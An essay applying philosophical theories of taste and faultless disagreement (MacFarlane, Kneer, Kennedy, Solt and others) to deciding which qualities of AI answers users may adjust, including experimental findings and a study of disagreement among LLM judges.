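The function doesn't settle which judge matters when somebody asks whether Ana spoke truly. Non-indexical contextualists say it is always the speaker. They agree with relativists that Ana and Ben assert and deny the same thing, but think that Ana's own sense of humour determines whether her assertion is true. Berškytė and Stevens repeat the philosopher John MacFarlane's objection that if Ben thinks what Ana said is false, he must be mistaken, because her standard makes it true. The account therefore puts Ben at fault, although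 it was meant to leave both of them faultless.

MacFarlane's own view, developed in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), is that the standard belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. Ana's claim is therefore true as she assesses it and false as Ben does. Ana may also assess it differently later, if her tastes change. MacFarlane recalls telling his mother as a child that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and if someone reminded him of the remark, he would take it back. He wouldn't say that they *were* tasty, since their flavour hasn't changed, or that he had only meant "tasty to me", since he took himself to be disagreeing with the adults who disliked them.

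He proposes two rules for assertions. Applied to taste, they amount to this:

- **Truth rule:** a speaker may assert a claim only if it is true by the standard she has when she asserts it.
- **Retraction rule:** a speaker must take back an earlier claim if it is not true by the standard she has now.

The truth rule doesn't distinguish relativism from non-indexical contextualism, because at the moment of speaking the speaker and the assessor are the same person. MacFarlane needs the retraction rule to make the later assessor's standard matter. In his view, an assertion commits the speaker to something, and retracting it cancels that commitment. If Ana now thinks the pun isn't funny, she can't stand by her earlier claim that it is.

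Suppose that Ana called the pun funny in March and has gone off it by June, and that Ben never liked it. The accounts then differ as follows:

| Account | Does Ben deny what Ana asserted? | Her claim, assessed by Ana in March | By Ana in June | By Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with the speaker's standard | No | True | True | True |
| Non-indexical contextualism | Yes | True | True | True |
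| MacFarlane's relativism | Yes | True | False | False |

For a relativist, a setting fixes the perspective from which the model assesses its answers. Suppose the model, using Ana's saved preferences, told her in March that a film was very funny. In June she changes those preferences and asks whether what it said was true. A model that followed MacFarlane's rule would retract the claim. A contextualist model would reply that the claim was true, given what she liked at the time. Either model should stop recommending films like that one, so for most purposes the developer needn't choose between the two views.

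### Do people take it back?

Marques and García-Carpintero deny that speakers have any duty to retract when their tastes change. MacFarlane's rules are meant to describe how people use language, so experiments can help settle the matter. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, turned the fish-sticks story into a questionnaire. John, aged five, loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later he says he no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally then tells him, "So what you said back when you were five was false", and others that she tells him he is "required to take back" what he said. Participants rated their agreement with her from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement). Kneer wrote a similar story about whether building sandcastles is fun.

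Kneer analysed 164 people's answers across the two stories, and on average they disagreed with Sally in both. For fish sticks, the average rating was 2.24 for "false" and 2.77 for "required to take back". For sandcastles, the averages were 2.21 and 2.34. Because twenty years might be too long to expect someone to stand by a remark, Kneer ran another version in which a man stops liking salmon within a few weeks. The 87 people who answered gave similar average ratings of 2.41 and 2.51.

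He then compared these stories with versions in which the speaker's taste had not changed. The averages from 297 people, across all three subjects, were:

| Speaker's taste | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, but not now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Liked it then and now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Never liked it | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The results in the falsity column count heavily against MacFarlane's prediction. Participants were quite willing to call a taste claim false when the speaker had never liked the food, but when his taste had changed, they answered almost as if it had stayed the same.

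The retraction ratings are harder to interpret. Even when the speaker had never liked the food, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that he was required to take his remark back. Kneer concludes that English speakers follow no general rule requiring retraction. Perhaps they don't, but participants may also have found "required" too strong a word for a remark about fish sticks. If people won't demand a retraction of something they think was false all along, their refusal to demand one after a change of taste is weak evidence about relativism in particular.

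Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin had asked whether a retraction would be "appropriate", rather than "required". In their story, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and an email then shows that he is in Berkeley. Participants did not think that Sally had said something false, but they did think it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, repeated the study with both words. Participants again thought that a retraction would be appropriate, but did not think it was required. This result counts against MacFarlane's rule as he states it. It leaves room for a weaker relativist rule that permits people to withdraw an old claim, though a contextualist could accept that rule too.

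If people needn't retract, contextualists have less to explain. In *Denial and retraction*, Zakkou (2019) had counted retraction among the facts that first led philosophers from contextualism to relativism, and extended contextualism to accommodate it. But in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024) see two serious problems in MacFarlane's account of why retraction matters to the debate, and they re-evaluate Kneer's findings in their own framework.

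Dinges and Zakkou asked people what they themselves would say, leaving retraction aside. Participants imagined trying a new bubblegum called Yumble and telling a friend either that it was tasty or that it wasn't. In the scenario, their taste had changed a few weeks later, and the friend reminded them of the remark. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two answers, "What I said was false" and "What I said was true". Each answer also gave their new verdict on the gum, as in "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty".

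The 289 participants were divided. Those who had started out liking the gum gave "true" an average of 47 and "false" 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had started out disliking it preferred "false", by 54 to 38. Individuals typically held firmer views than these averages suggest, rating one answer more than 50 points above the other. To check that people weren't simply avoiding the negative word "isn't", Dinges and Zakkou replaced "is tasty" and "isn't tasty" with "tastes good" and "tastes bad", and 251 new participants showed a similar pattern. To check that people understood the task, they changed the original remark to "I find Yumble tasty" or "I don't find Yumble tasty", and another 252 participants clearly preferred "true".

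Dinges and Zakkou propose that "tasty" is ambiguous between a contextualist and a relativist meaning, and that nothing in the story shows which the speaker intended. They explain the difference between the two groups by a tendency to interpret criticism harshly. On the relativist reading, a speaker who says "Yumble isn't tasty" invites everybody in the conversation to reject the gum, which is worse for Yumble than a report that one person dislikes it. People therefore choose that reading slightly more often for a negative verdict, and later call the claim false. This fits the results, but they admit that their evidence for the tendency is mostly intuitive.

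They also consider a contextualist explanation, in which some participants took "tasty" to mean tasty to people in general. They reply that one piece of gum is not enough evidence for such a claim, so participants should have preferred the personal reading. A contextualist could object that people often generalise from one piece of gum.

Kneer suspects the wording, because "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" is awkward to say even for someone who believes it. He reports three further experiments, designed to fix this, that support contextualism. Dinges and Zakkou had already argued that people should still prefer an awkward truth to a plain falsehood, but it seems optimistic to expect this of people answering questionnaires. Overall, the experiments favour contextualism on whether an old taste claim was true, but they also suggest that some speakers sometimes use "tasty" in the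 way MacFarlane describes.

None of this answers the objection that contextualists can't explain disagreement about taste. Kneer himself says that his 2021 experiments concern changes of taste in one person and can't settle how to explain disputes between two people.

### Frege's objection

Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, thought that relative truth would rule out disagreement too. If something were true only for the person who held it, he wrote, "there would be no contradiction between the opinions of different people". Berškytė and Stevens accept this part of his argument and use it against Lasersohn.

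Lasersohn counts two claims as contradictory if there is no judge and world relative to which both are true. Berškytė and Stevens add that there must also be none relative to which both are false. "The pun is funny" and "the pun is not funny" meet this definition, since they cannot both be true relative to Ana or anyone else. But the definition still allows two judges to accept one claim each. Dugas objected to Kölbel's relativism on similar grounds. Berškytė and Stevens propose that relativists speak of contradiction only relative to one judge at a time, which means that Ana and Ben do not contradict each other.

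MacFarlane explains disagreement by accuracy instead. Ana and Ben disagree because, from whichever perspective we assess their views, at most one of them is accurate. Berškytė and Stevens reply that this leaves the same gap, since Ana's view may be accurate from her perspective and Ben's from his, and her holding her view does not prevent him from holding his. MacFarlane might answer that anyone who assesses the two views has to do so from some perspective, and will find one of them inaccurate. But this explains why an assessor can't side with both, not what Ana and Ben have to quarrel about, which is what Frege wanted to know.

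Philosophers also dispute whether both sides of a disagreement about taste can be right. MacFarlane denies that anybody can coherently say, "I disagree with you about that, but what you believe is true". He thinks relativists should avoid the phrase "faultless disagreement" because it has too many meanings. Berškytė and Stevens reply that an onlooker can say, "Yvonne and Wendy disagree, but what they both believe is true". One of the journal's reviewers found even that a little odd. It is odd because, if truth depends on the assessor's standard, an onlooker with her own sense of humour should find either Ana's view or Ben's false. She can say that each view is true by its owner's standard, but that is a different claim, and a contextualist could make it too.

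### Attitudes instead of truths

Expressivists avoid Frege's objection because they don't rely on contradiction to explain disagreement. In the simplest version, "this is funny" has no truth conditions at all. Ana expresses amusement by saying it, and Ben expresses his lack of amusement by saying "no". Neither has stated a belief, so neither is mistaken, but they may still be at odds, as two people are when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. On this view, a setting conveys the user's attitude to the model, and it doesn't supply a standard of truth because the judgement is neither true nor false.

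The standard difficulty with saying that taste words only express liking or disliking is that people also use them in sentences that express neither. Smith imagines a wine critic who reasons that if one burgundy is delicious, then another by the same maker in the same style must be delicious too. His companion agrees that the second wine is not delicious, so the critic concludes that the first is not delicious either. The argument is valid, but the critic expresses no liking for the first wine when he says "*if* this is delicious". If "delicious" only expresses liking, it is hard to say what the word contributes there, or why the conclusion follows. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege–Geach problem.

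Expressivists have tried to solve this problem. Allan Gibbard developed a logic for attitudes, though Smith doubts such a logic could cover every case. Simon Blackburn allows people to call evaluative sentences true in a thin sense, in which "it is true that this is delicious" adds nothing to "this is delicious". Smith replies that well-informed critics would then have nothing substantial to dispute, and it would be hard to see why they keep arguing. He also thinks that a critic who calls a wine delicious is trying to say something about the wine, not just about his own attitude to it.

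Berškytė and Stevens combine the two approaches in a theory they call Expressive-Relativism. On this theory, a taste sentence has a relative truth condition, as in Lasersohn's theory, and also expresses an attitude. Their evidence for the attitude includes an example from the linguist Christopher Potts. Chuck thinks his red vases are ugly and lets Edna take one. Edna, who likes them, tells her housemate that Chuck said she could have one of his "lovely" vases. Although she is reporting Chuck's words, "lovely" conveys her own opinion. Berškytė and Stevens argue that "fun" and "tasty" can behave in the same way.

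They represent the attitude as a triple of judge, polarity and object, where the polarity is positive, neutral or negative. For the pun, the two parts are:

| | Truth condition | Attitude expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "This is funny" | True relative to judges who find the pun funny | ⟨Ana, +, the pun⟩ |
| Ben: "This isn't funny" | True relative to judges who don't | ⟨Ben, neutral, the pun⟩ |

Ben's attitude is neutral because calling a pun "not funny" only withholds the positive attitude, and someone who does so may still think the pun harmless. The truth conditions explain why both speakers can be right, and they also deal with the embedding problem. In "if this is funny, so is the one about the toaster", the speaker asserts neither half and so expresses no attitude, but logic still applies because both halves have truth conditions.

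The attitudes are supposed to explain the disagreement. By expressing amusement, Ana commits herself to assessing the pun from perspectives on which it is funny, and Ben refuses to accept those perspectives. They disagree about which perspective to take, and each is trying to persuade the other. This answers Frege, but it depends on Ana and Ben wanting to share a perspective. One person's positive attitude doesn't by itself conflict with another's neutral attitude, just as one person's hunger doesn't conflict with another's full stomach. Berškytė and Stevens start from relativism but reach much the same position as the contextualists Marques and García-Carpintero. On both accounts, the dispute lasts only as long as somebody minds that the other person sees things differently. On the hybrid account, when Ana chooses her setting, she tells the model which perspective to take, and Ben doesn't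 have to take it too.

### Whether the test needs a winner

If simple contextualism is true, Ana and Ben are making different claims, so they don't have a faultless disagreement. Taken literally, the necessity half of the test would then forbid users to adjust humour. That would be a strange reason to take the choice away from Ana, because the case for letting her choose was that neither she nor Ben is wrong, which contextualists accept. It didn't depend on whether the two contradict each other.

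A developer could therefore ask only whether one person can sincerely say "it is" and another "it isn't" without either being wrong. Contextualists, relativists and expressivists would all say yes about the pun, although MacFarlane's yes depends on what "wrong" means. He would allow Ana to call Ben's view false, but by his truth rule Ben did nothing improper in asserting it. The developer can use this test without choosing among the three theories.

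But the looser version also lets in sentences that have nothing to do with taste. Marques and García-Carpintero mention a Canadian who says that January is a winter month and an Australian who says that it isn't, and neither is wrong. A user in Sydney may tell the model which hemisphere she lives in, but she can't make January a winter month there by preferring it to be one. The test should therefore require that both speakers can be right because their tastes or purposes differ, rather than their locations. To apply it, the developer needs a way to recognise taste that doesn't come from the test itself.

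The choice of theory also matters when the standard might belong to a group. Ana can set the standard if "funny" means funny to her, but if it means funny to people in general, "this is funny" is a claim about them and she may be mistaken. A developer can't tell from the theories which meaning a particular user has in mind, but the model can often work it out from the request or ask. Ana's taste for puns should decide which joke she gets when she wants one for herself, but her setting should not change the answer when she asks whether the guests at her brother's wedding will find a pun funny.

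## Separating what is measured, the standard and the weight

So far, Ana and Ben have disagreed over whole sentences, such as "this is too long" and "this is funny". A settings menu lists single words, such as "length", "clarity" or "humour", which nobody can assert or deny. Before applying the test, a developer therefore has to turn each label into sentences that two users could dispute. One label usually yields several sentences with different results.

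Suppose the model cuts its kettle answer after Ana's complaint, and she and Ben read the new version. A dispute about its length could concern any of three claims:

- **Measurement:** "The answer has 412 words."
- **Standard:** "The answer is too long."
- **Weight:** "For an answer like this, brevity matters more than completeness."

The measurement fails the test of faultless disagreement. If Ana counts 412 words and Ben counts 398, at least one of them has miscounted, unless they treat hyphenated words differently, in which case they can agree on a rule and count again. The standard passes, because they can agree on 412 and still differ over whether that is too many, without either being mistaken. The weight usually passes too. Ana reads the instructions standing at the sink, while Ben wants to understand limescale, so each can be right about what matters more for their own purpose. But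 if Ana puts brevity first because she wrongly thinks she remembers the steps, she has made a mistake that the model could point out.

A user may therefore change the standard or the weight, but not the measurement. This hardly matters for word counts, since few people want a model to report 412 words as 300. It matters more when the measurement is how many of the known hazards an answer covers. A user can ask for a version without the safety warnings, but the model should not tell her that it covers every hazard.

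### "Long" and "longer"

Kennedy (2012), in *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*, compares adjectives with their comparative forms to find out where faultless disagreement arises. If Anna says that Carla is rich and Beatrice says that she isn't, neither need be wrong, even if both are comparing Carla with the same group of people, because they may draw the line in different places. But if Anna says that Carla is richer than David, and Beatrice says that David is richer, one of them is wrong. With "tasty", even the comparative allows faultless disagreement. Anna can say that the tripe is tastier than the haggis, and Beatrice can say the reverse, and neither need be mistaken.

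Kennedy explains this by treating an adjective as a function that assigns a degree to each thing. Applied to a model's answers, his account comes to this:

- x is longer than y if length(x) > length(y).
- x is long if length(x) ≥ s, where s is the length that counts as significant in the context.
- x is funnier than y, for a reader j, if funniness(j, x) > funniness(j, y).

Readers can disagree faultlessly about the standard s, but not about the two lengths. How funny a joke is depends on the reader, so disagreement about humour begins before anyone sets a threshold. A developer can therefore give every user the same word counter, but can't build one program that scores jokes for all of them.

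Some words have both kinds of meaning. In another of Kennedy's examples, the flight from Chicago to Tokyo takes 13 hours and 5 minutes, and the flight to Hong Kong takes 15 hours and 40 minutes. Beatrice says the Tokyo flight is longer. If she means time on the clock, she is wrong. But if she flies economy to Tokyo and first class to Hong Kong, she may mean how long each flight feels, and then she and Anna can disagree faultlessly. Ana might similarly call 300 words of dense legal prose longer than 412 words of numbered steps. If she then asks for something shorter, a model that only removes words may not give her what she wants.

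The verb "find" can help separate the two meanings. Beatrice can say that she *finds* the Tokyo flight longer, but only to report her experience. A cook can find the frosting thick but would not say that she finds it two centimetres thick. An airline with a weight limit can *consider* a bag heavy, but it would be strange to say that the airline *finds* it heavy. "I find this answer clearer" sounds natural, which suggests that "clearer" has an experiential meaning. Kennedy admits that the contrast is subtle, and it doesn't work for every word. "I find this object green" sounds odd even though greenness has a qualitative side. He suggests this may be because people assume that everybody experiences colour alike.

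### Words that combine several measurements

"Clear" and "good" are harder to classify than "long" or "funny". In *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales* (2018), Stephanie Solt tested 35 adjectives on 91 native speakers of English. Participants read short dialogues in which two people disagreed over a comparison, such as whether Tommy's shirt or his brother Billy's was dirtier. For each one, they said whether one of the speakers had to be wrong or the question was a matter of opinion.

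Participants almost always said that only one speaker could be right about "taller", "older" or "more expensive". They almost always called it a matter of opinion when the word was "tastier", "more beautiful" or another evaluative adjective, a class in which Solt included "good". But they split over a large third group, which included "sharp", "rough", "clean", "dirty" and "salty". In that group, they leaned towards fact for "straight" and towards opinion for "dirty". Solt allows that further research might change the boundaries between the groups, but thinks a mixed group clearly exists.

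She explains the mixed group with two shirts. One is clean apart from a grass stain on the sleeve, and the other is slightly dingy all over. Which is dirtier depends on how much a stain counts against general dinginess. Her simplified formula for dirtiness is, in effect:

dirtiness(x) = (k₁ × amount of dirt of kind 1 + k₂ × amount of dirt of kind 2 + …) / size of x

A laboratory could measure every amount in this formula, but people can still disagree about which kinds of dirt to include and about the weights k. The word "dirtier" therefore implies a choice of weights, although it sounds like a measurement.

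Kennedy left open whether faultless disagreements over "rich" and over "tastier" share a source. Solt reports that Kennedy later proposed "dimensional uncertainty" as a possible source of both. On this proposal, people are uncertain which considerations go into the standard for "tall", and different judges combine the qualities relevant to "tasty" differently. Solt instead argues for two sources, the combining of several dimensions and dependence on a judge. If somebody says one shirt is dirtier than another, a listener can naturally ask, "In what respect?" If somebody says the chili is tastier than the soup, the more natural question is "What makes you say that?" The chili's saltiness and texture are reasons for the speaker's judgement, but they do not together make up its tastiness.

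Solt also points out that a single person may say "it depends" about the two shirts, because the answer varies with what the shirt is for. Differences between judges can't explain that. For a developer, this means a weight may depend on the task as much as on the person. Ana wants brevity when she descales a kettle but may well want completeness when she asks about her tax return.

Solt did not test "clear", but it seems to belong with "dirty". Ana thinks the numbered version of the kettle answer is clearer because its sentences are short. Ben prefers the version that explains what limescale is. Both can say in what respect their version is clearer. A program can count the words in a sentence or check whether the answer defines a term. How much definitions matter relative to short sentences is a weight, and whether the result is clear *enough* depends on a standard. When Ana says "this is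 clear", she is judging the measurable features, their weights and the standard together.

Solt draws on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that the function of "good" is to commend. Someone may call a strawberry good because it is large, red and juicy, but they are also recommending it, so "good" does not just mean "large, red and juicy". Ana and Ben could therefore agree on every measurable feature of an answer and still disagree about whether it is good. If a setting were labelled "better answers", the model would have to infer which features the user wants more of.

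These distinctions suggest a procedure for any label:

1. Write a sentence about a particular answer that one user could assert and another deny.
2. Turn it into a comparison between two answers. If only one side can be right, as with "A has more words than B", the comparison is a measurement, and a dispute over "too many" concerns the standard.
3. If both sides could be right about the comparison, ask each in what respect they mean it. When they name respects, as Ana and Ben do for "clearer", treat each one as a new label and start again. Any disagreement that remains about how much each respect counts is about weights.
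4. If they can name no respects, and can only describe their reaction ("it made me laugh"), the comparison itself depends on the reader.
5. Apply the test separately to each claim that results.

For three common labels, the procedure might produce these claims:

| Label | Measurement (fails the test) | Standard (passes) | Weight (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "It has 412 words" | "It is too long" | "Brevity matters more than completeness" |
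| Clarity | "Its sentences average 14 words" | "Its sentences are too long" | "Defining terms matters more than short sentences" |
| Humour | "It contains a pun" | "The pun is funny" | "A joke is worth an extra sentence" |

The entries in the standard column apply when users are judging for themselves. When they judge for other people, they can be wrong. Ben can be wrong about whether the sentences are too long for a class of eight-year-olds, and Ana can be wrong about what the wedding guests will find funny.

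### A weighted sum

Many methods for making models steerable represent a trade-off as a weighted sum. The developer trains a separate reward model to score each quality, the user supplies a weight for each, and the system favours answers with a high total. With two qualities, the total for an answer y is:

S(y) = w₁ × completeness(y) + w₂ × brevity(y), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose that answer A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for brevity, and that answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Ben gives completeness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2. For him, A totals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and B totals 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. Ana's weights are 0.3 and 0.7:

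| Answer | Completeness | Brevity | Ben's total (0.8, 0.2) | Ana's total (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.48 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | **0.74** |

Ben gets A and Ana gets B, although they accept the same four scores. The two answers tie when completeness has a weight of 0.625, and any higher weight favours A.

Some disagreements cannot come from different weights. Suppose a third answer, C, scores 0.5 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity. B beats it on both, so B has the higher total whatever the weights, as long as neither is negative. If Ben still prefers C, either he disagrees with the scores or he cares about something the sum leaves out, such as humor. Changing his weights for completeness and brevity would not give him what he wants.

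The scores themselves also depend on choices. Perhaps the developer defined brevity as 1 minus the number of words divided by 1,000, which would mean that A has 700 words and B has 200. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60. If the developer divides by 2,000 instead, A's brevity rises to 0.65 and B's to 0.90, and A wins by 0.775 to 0.75, although neither the answers nor the user's weights have changed. A user therefore can't tell what a weight of 0.5 means without knowing the scale, and a developer who offers sliders but chooses the scale privately still controls part of the trade-off. The completeness score also depends on a choice, because somebody had to decide which points a complete answer should cover.

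A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. That seems acceptable for brevity and background detail, but less obviously so when the low score is for accuracy. Whether users may give accuracy a low weight depends on the necessity half of the test.

### What 21 model judges agreed on

Developers often use language models instead of human raters to decide which of two answers is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why these judges disagree. It separates "perception", how a judge compares two answers on a particular attribute, from "prioritization", how much that attribute affects the judge's overall choice. Prioritization corresponds to the weight. Perception covers more than measurement, because the attributes include insightfulness and warmth as well as verbosity.

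The team collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each of 21 models chose the better answer in each pair, and separately compared the two on 87 attributes. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, to detect models that favoured the first or second answer because of its position. They excluded two small models from the main analysis for doing so. Among the other 19, pairs of models agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons counted when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners.

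In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two suggestions for a home workout. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent readings rated answer A more insightful. This looks much like Ana and Ben agreeing on the scores but choosing different answers.

The 85.9 per cent, however, counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same definite verdict in both orders, which was 22 per cent of the total. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement between judges that chose different winners falls to 69.5 per cent. When Cao and colleagues compared attributes with overall choices on the same pairs, using single readings for both, agreement was about 77 per cent for each, so the apparent advantage of attributes disappeared. Judges often agree when both reliably detect a difference, but often at least one of them does not.

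A small human study gave a similar result. Seven raters judged 23 pairs of answers, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, the raters agreed on the better answer 57.6 per cent of the time and on the selected attributes 92.8 per cent of the time. But the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to see, and asked about only two or three attributes in each. The raters also gave their overall choice first, which may have influenced what they said about the attributes. The study shows that people can agree on the attributes of two answers and still disagree about which is better, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

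To estimate each judge's weights, Cao and colleagues used a version of the weighted sum:

Pr(judge j prefers A) ≈ σ(bⱼ + wⱼ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ lists the judge's verdicts on the 87 attributes, wⱼ lists the corresponding weights, and bⱼ is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The weights were stable when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, but they varied between judges. Even when the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same attribute verdicts, Gemma-4-31B weighted instruction-following above a correct final answer, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

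The researchers then kept the attribute verdicts unchanged and fitted new weights to each dataset's own labels, which recorded the preferences of people or models, or a benchmark's official answer. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The weights that worked for one dataset could fail for another. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79 per cent of the time in the Nectar dataset but only 27 per cent of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A company that trains on one such dataset therefore chooses a weight for length, even if unintentionally.

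Cao and colleagues found that two judges who gave reliable verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes, and agreed on every one, still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent when judges disagreed on at least one attribute. Different weights may account for much of the 14.5 per cent, but so may noise, qualities outside the list, or differences of degree, since the researchers analysed only which answer had more of an attribute, not how much more.

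### The trouble with factual accuracy

The average also hides large differences between attributes. For all 21 judges, the results on pairs where two judges chose different winners included these:

| Attribute | Agreement between judges | Comparisons in which both gave a reliable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Humour | 92.2% | 4.8% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Conciseness | 76.6% | 35.3% |
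| Clarity | 70.1% | 26.7% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Some of these results fit the three-way split well. Judges agreed more about verbosity than about conciseness, perhaps because "more verbose" is close to a word count, whereas "concise" suggests that an answer is no longer than it needs to be. Agreement about humour was also high. When one user asked whether 1 + 1 was 11, 19 of the 21 judges found more humour in the answer that played along, which they could do by recognising the joke without deciding whether it was funny.

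Agreement on factual accuracy was 64.2 per cent, which is low for the attribute that most plainly ought to fail the test, since guessing at random would produce 50 per cent. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of fact and disagreement as a sign of taste would let users adjust accuracy but not humour.

This is partly because the table covers only pairs on which the judges chose different winners. A judge that thinks A is more accurate will usually prefer A, so the judges already disagreed about accuracy on many of these pairs. When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed about factual accuracy 86.9 per cent of the time. A judge that already prefers A may also rate it as more accurate for that reason. Agreement about harmfulness was nearly the same whether or not the judges chose the same winner, but they reliably detected a difference in harmfulness in only one comparison in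 twenty, and those may have been the obvious cases.

"More accurate" can combine several measurements, as "dirtier" does. Suppose one answer about ethanol gives the boiling point as 87 degrees but is otherwise correct, while another gives the correct boiling point but makes three small errors about the history of distilling. Two judges could know all the facts and still disagree about which answer is more accurate, because they weigh one serious error against three minor ones differently. That disagreement might be faultless, unlike a disagreement about whether ethanol boils at 87 degrees. The figures don't show how often the judges had each kind of dispute.

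Many of the disagreements may be mistakes. If one of the two answers was more accurate in every comparison, one of the judges was wrong whenever they differed, which was 35.8 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues caution that disagreement alone does not make a question subjective, since outside evidence may settle it. Agreement does not make harmfulness a matter of fact either, because models with similar training may share a standard that many users would reject. To separate mistakes from differences of standard or weight, a developer needs evidence beyond the rate of agreement, such as repeated ratings from the same people.

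## Asking people whether both sides could be right

A developer who wants to know whether anyone in a dispute has made a mistake could ask people. Linguists and psychologists already do this by showing participants a short dispute and asking whether both speakers can be right or one must be wrong. Solt tested her adjectives in much the same way. The method costs little to run and works for any response quality that one person can assert and another deny. But small changes in the dispute, or in who judges it, can change the result.

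### Using a dispute to measure subjectivity

In *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences*, Scontras, Degen and Goodman suspected that English speakers say "the big blue box" rather than "the blue big box" because they put the more subjective adjective further from the noun. To measure how subjective 26 adjectives were, they asked people to place each one on a slider between "completely objective" and "completely subjective". Because people may understand "subjective" differently, they also asked 40 participants to judge disputes. For example, Mary says, "That apple is old", and Bob replies, "That apple is not old". Participants rated whether both could be right or one had to be wrong. The researchers averaged the ratings for each adjective into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that participants always accepted that both speakers could be right.

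The scores closely matched the slider ratings (r² = 0.91) and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in which word orders people found natural. The word-order result is good evidence that the question measures a real difference between words, since people choosing between "big blue" and "blue big" aren't thinking about who is right. But each score is for a word, and a developer also needs to know about particular answers, some of which hardly anybody would call formal.

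The wording of the question matters too. *Could both be right?* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2017) asked participants separately whether each speaker was "wrong" or "could be right", and counted the disagreement as faultless if they said each could be right. That was reasonable in the experiment because participants could see the object in dispute. But if a developer asked the same two questions about the penalty Socrates proposed, a rater who had read neither Plato nor Xenophon might say that either speaker could be right only because she didn't know which one was. Her ignorance would then count as evidence that the question is a matter of taste. Asking whether both speakers can be right *together* reduces this risk, and offering "I can't tell" reduces it further.

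### Why popular opinions look correct

People are less willing to call a disagreement faultless when nearly everybody takes the same side. In *Arguing with experts*, Kaiser and Rudin describe a study they published in 2020, in which Americans judged disputes about food, such as one person saying that chocolate is delicious and another saying that it isn't. Participants saw more fault in disputes about popular foods, such as chocolate, doughnuts and pizza, than in disputes about foods that divide people, such as blue cheese and anchovies. Both kinds of dispute used the word "delicious", so its meaning alone can't explain the difference. In an unpublished repeat of the study, Kaiser and Rudin found the same pattern among participants who shared the usual opinion of a food and among those who didn't.

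This is a problem for the test. Suppose 95 of 100 users dislike emoji in an answer about a bereavement. If raters think the other five are more likely to be wrong, a developer with a strict cut-off might not let anybody turn emoji on. But those five users have the most to gain from a setting, since the default already suits everyone else.

One explanation is that people hear "this is delicious" as partly a claim about other people. Kaiser and Lee, in *On the generalizability of subjective opinions*, asked 48 participants to imagine overhearing an alien say "Hixes are fun" and to estimate how many of 100 randomly chosen aliens would agree. The researchers invented the word "hixes" so that nobody would already have a view. On average, participants estimated that more than half would agree. When the alien said "I think hixes are fun" or "I find hixes fun", the estimates were lower and no longer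 clearly above half.

If people hear taste claims as claims about what most people like, someone who says "chocolate is not delicious" does seem to get something wrong. A developer could make raters less likely to hear "this is too formal" that way by explaining that each speaker is choosing how the model should write to them. This is better than having the speakers say "I find this too formal" and "I don't", because each speaker would then only be reporting a reaction. Almost any rater would agree that both can be right, and the survey would no longer test anything.

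*Faultless disagreement judgments track adults’ estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs* compared people's ratings of whether both sides of a dispute could be right with their estimates of how many people out of 100 would use the same description, such as "pretty shirt". The ratings and estimates were related, but less strongly for words of praise or criticism such as "pretty".

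Foushee and Srinivasan's experiments show how little popularity can matter for such words. They showed students invented objects called pimwits, thin purple cylinders that varied in height and in how densely they were spotted. Two puppets looked at examples separately and then disagreed about a medium-sized pimwit. In one experiment, with 25 students, one puppet had seen only short pimwits and the other only tall ones. Every student said that both puppets could be right about whether the new pimwit was "tall" and about whether it was "pretty", but only 24 per cent said so about "spotted".

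In another experiment, with 33 students, both puppets had seen the same examples. Now only 56 per cent said that both could be right about "tall", but the students still almost always said so about "pretty", even though all 33 thought the spotted pimwit was pretty. The results for chocolate were different, perhaps because Foushee and Srinivasan's question allowed only two verdicts on each speaker, while Kaiser and Rudin's scale could register a slight lean towards "one person is wrong". It may also matter that people know how popular chocolate is but don't know what others think of pimwits.

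"Too long" and "too formal" probably resemble "tall" in this respect, because both depend on where a person draws the line. If a developer tells raters that Ana mostly reads text messages and Ben mostly reads contracts, the raters will have a reason for the difference and may be more willing to say that both can be right about formality. Including this background is fair, since real users do differ in what they read. But even one sentence of background could change the raters' answers, so the developer should run the survey both with and without it.

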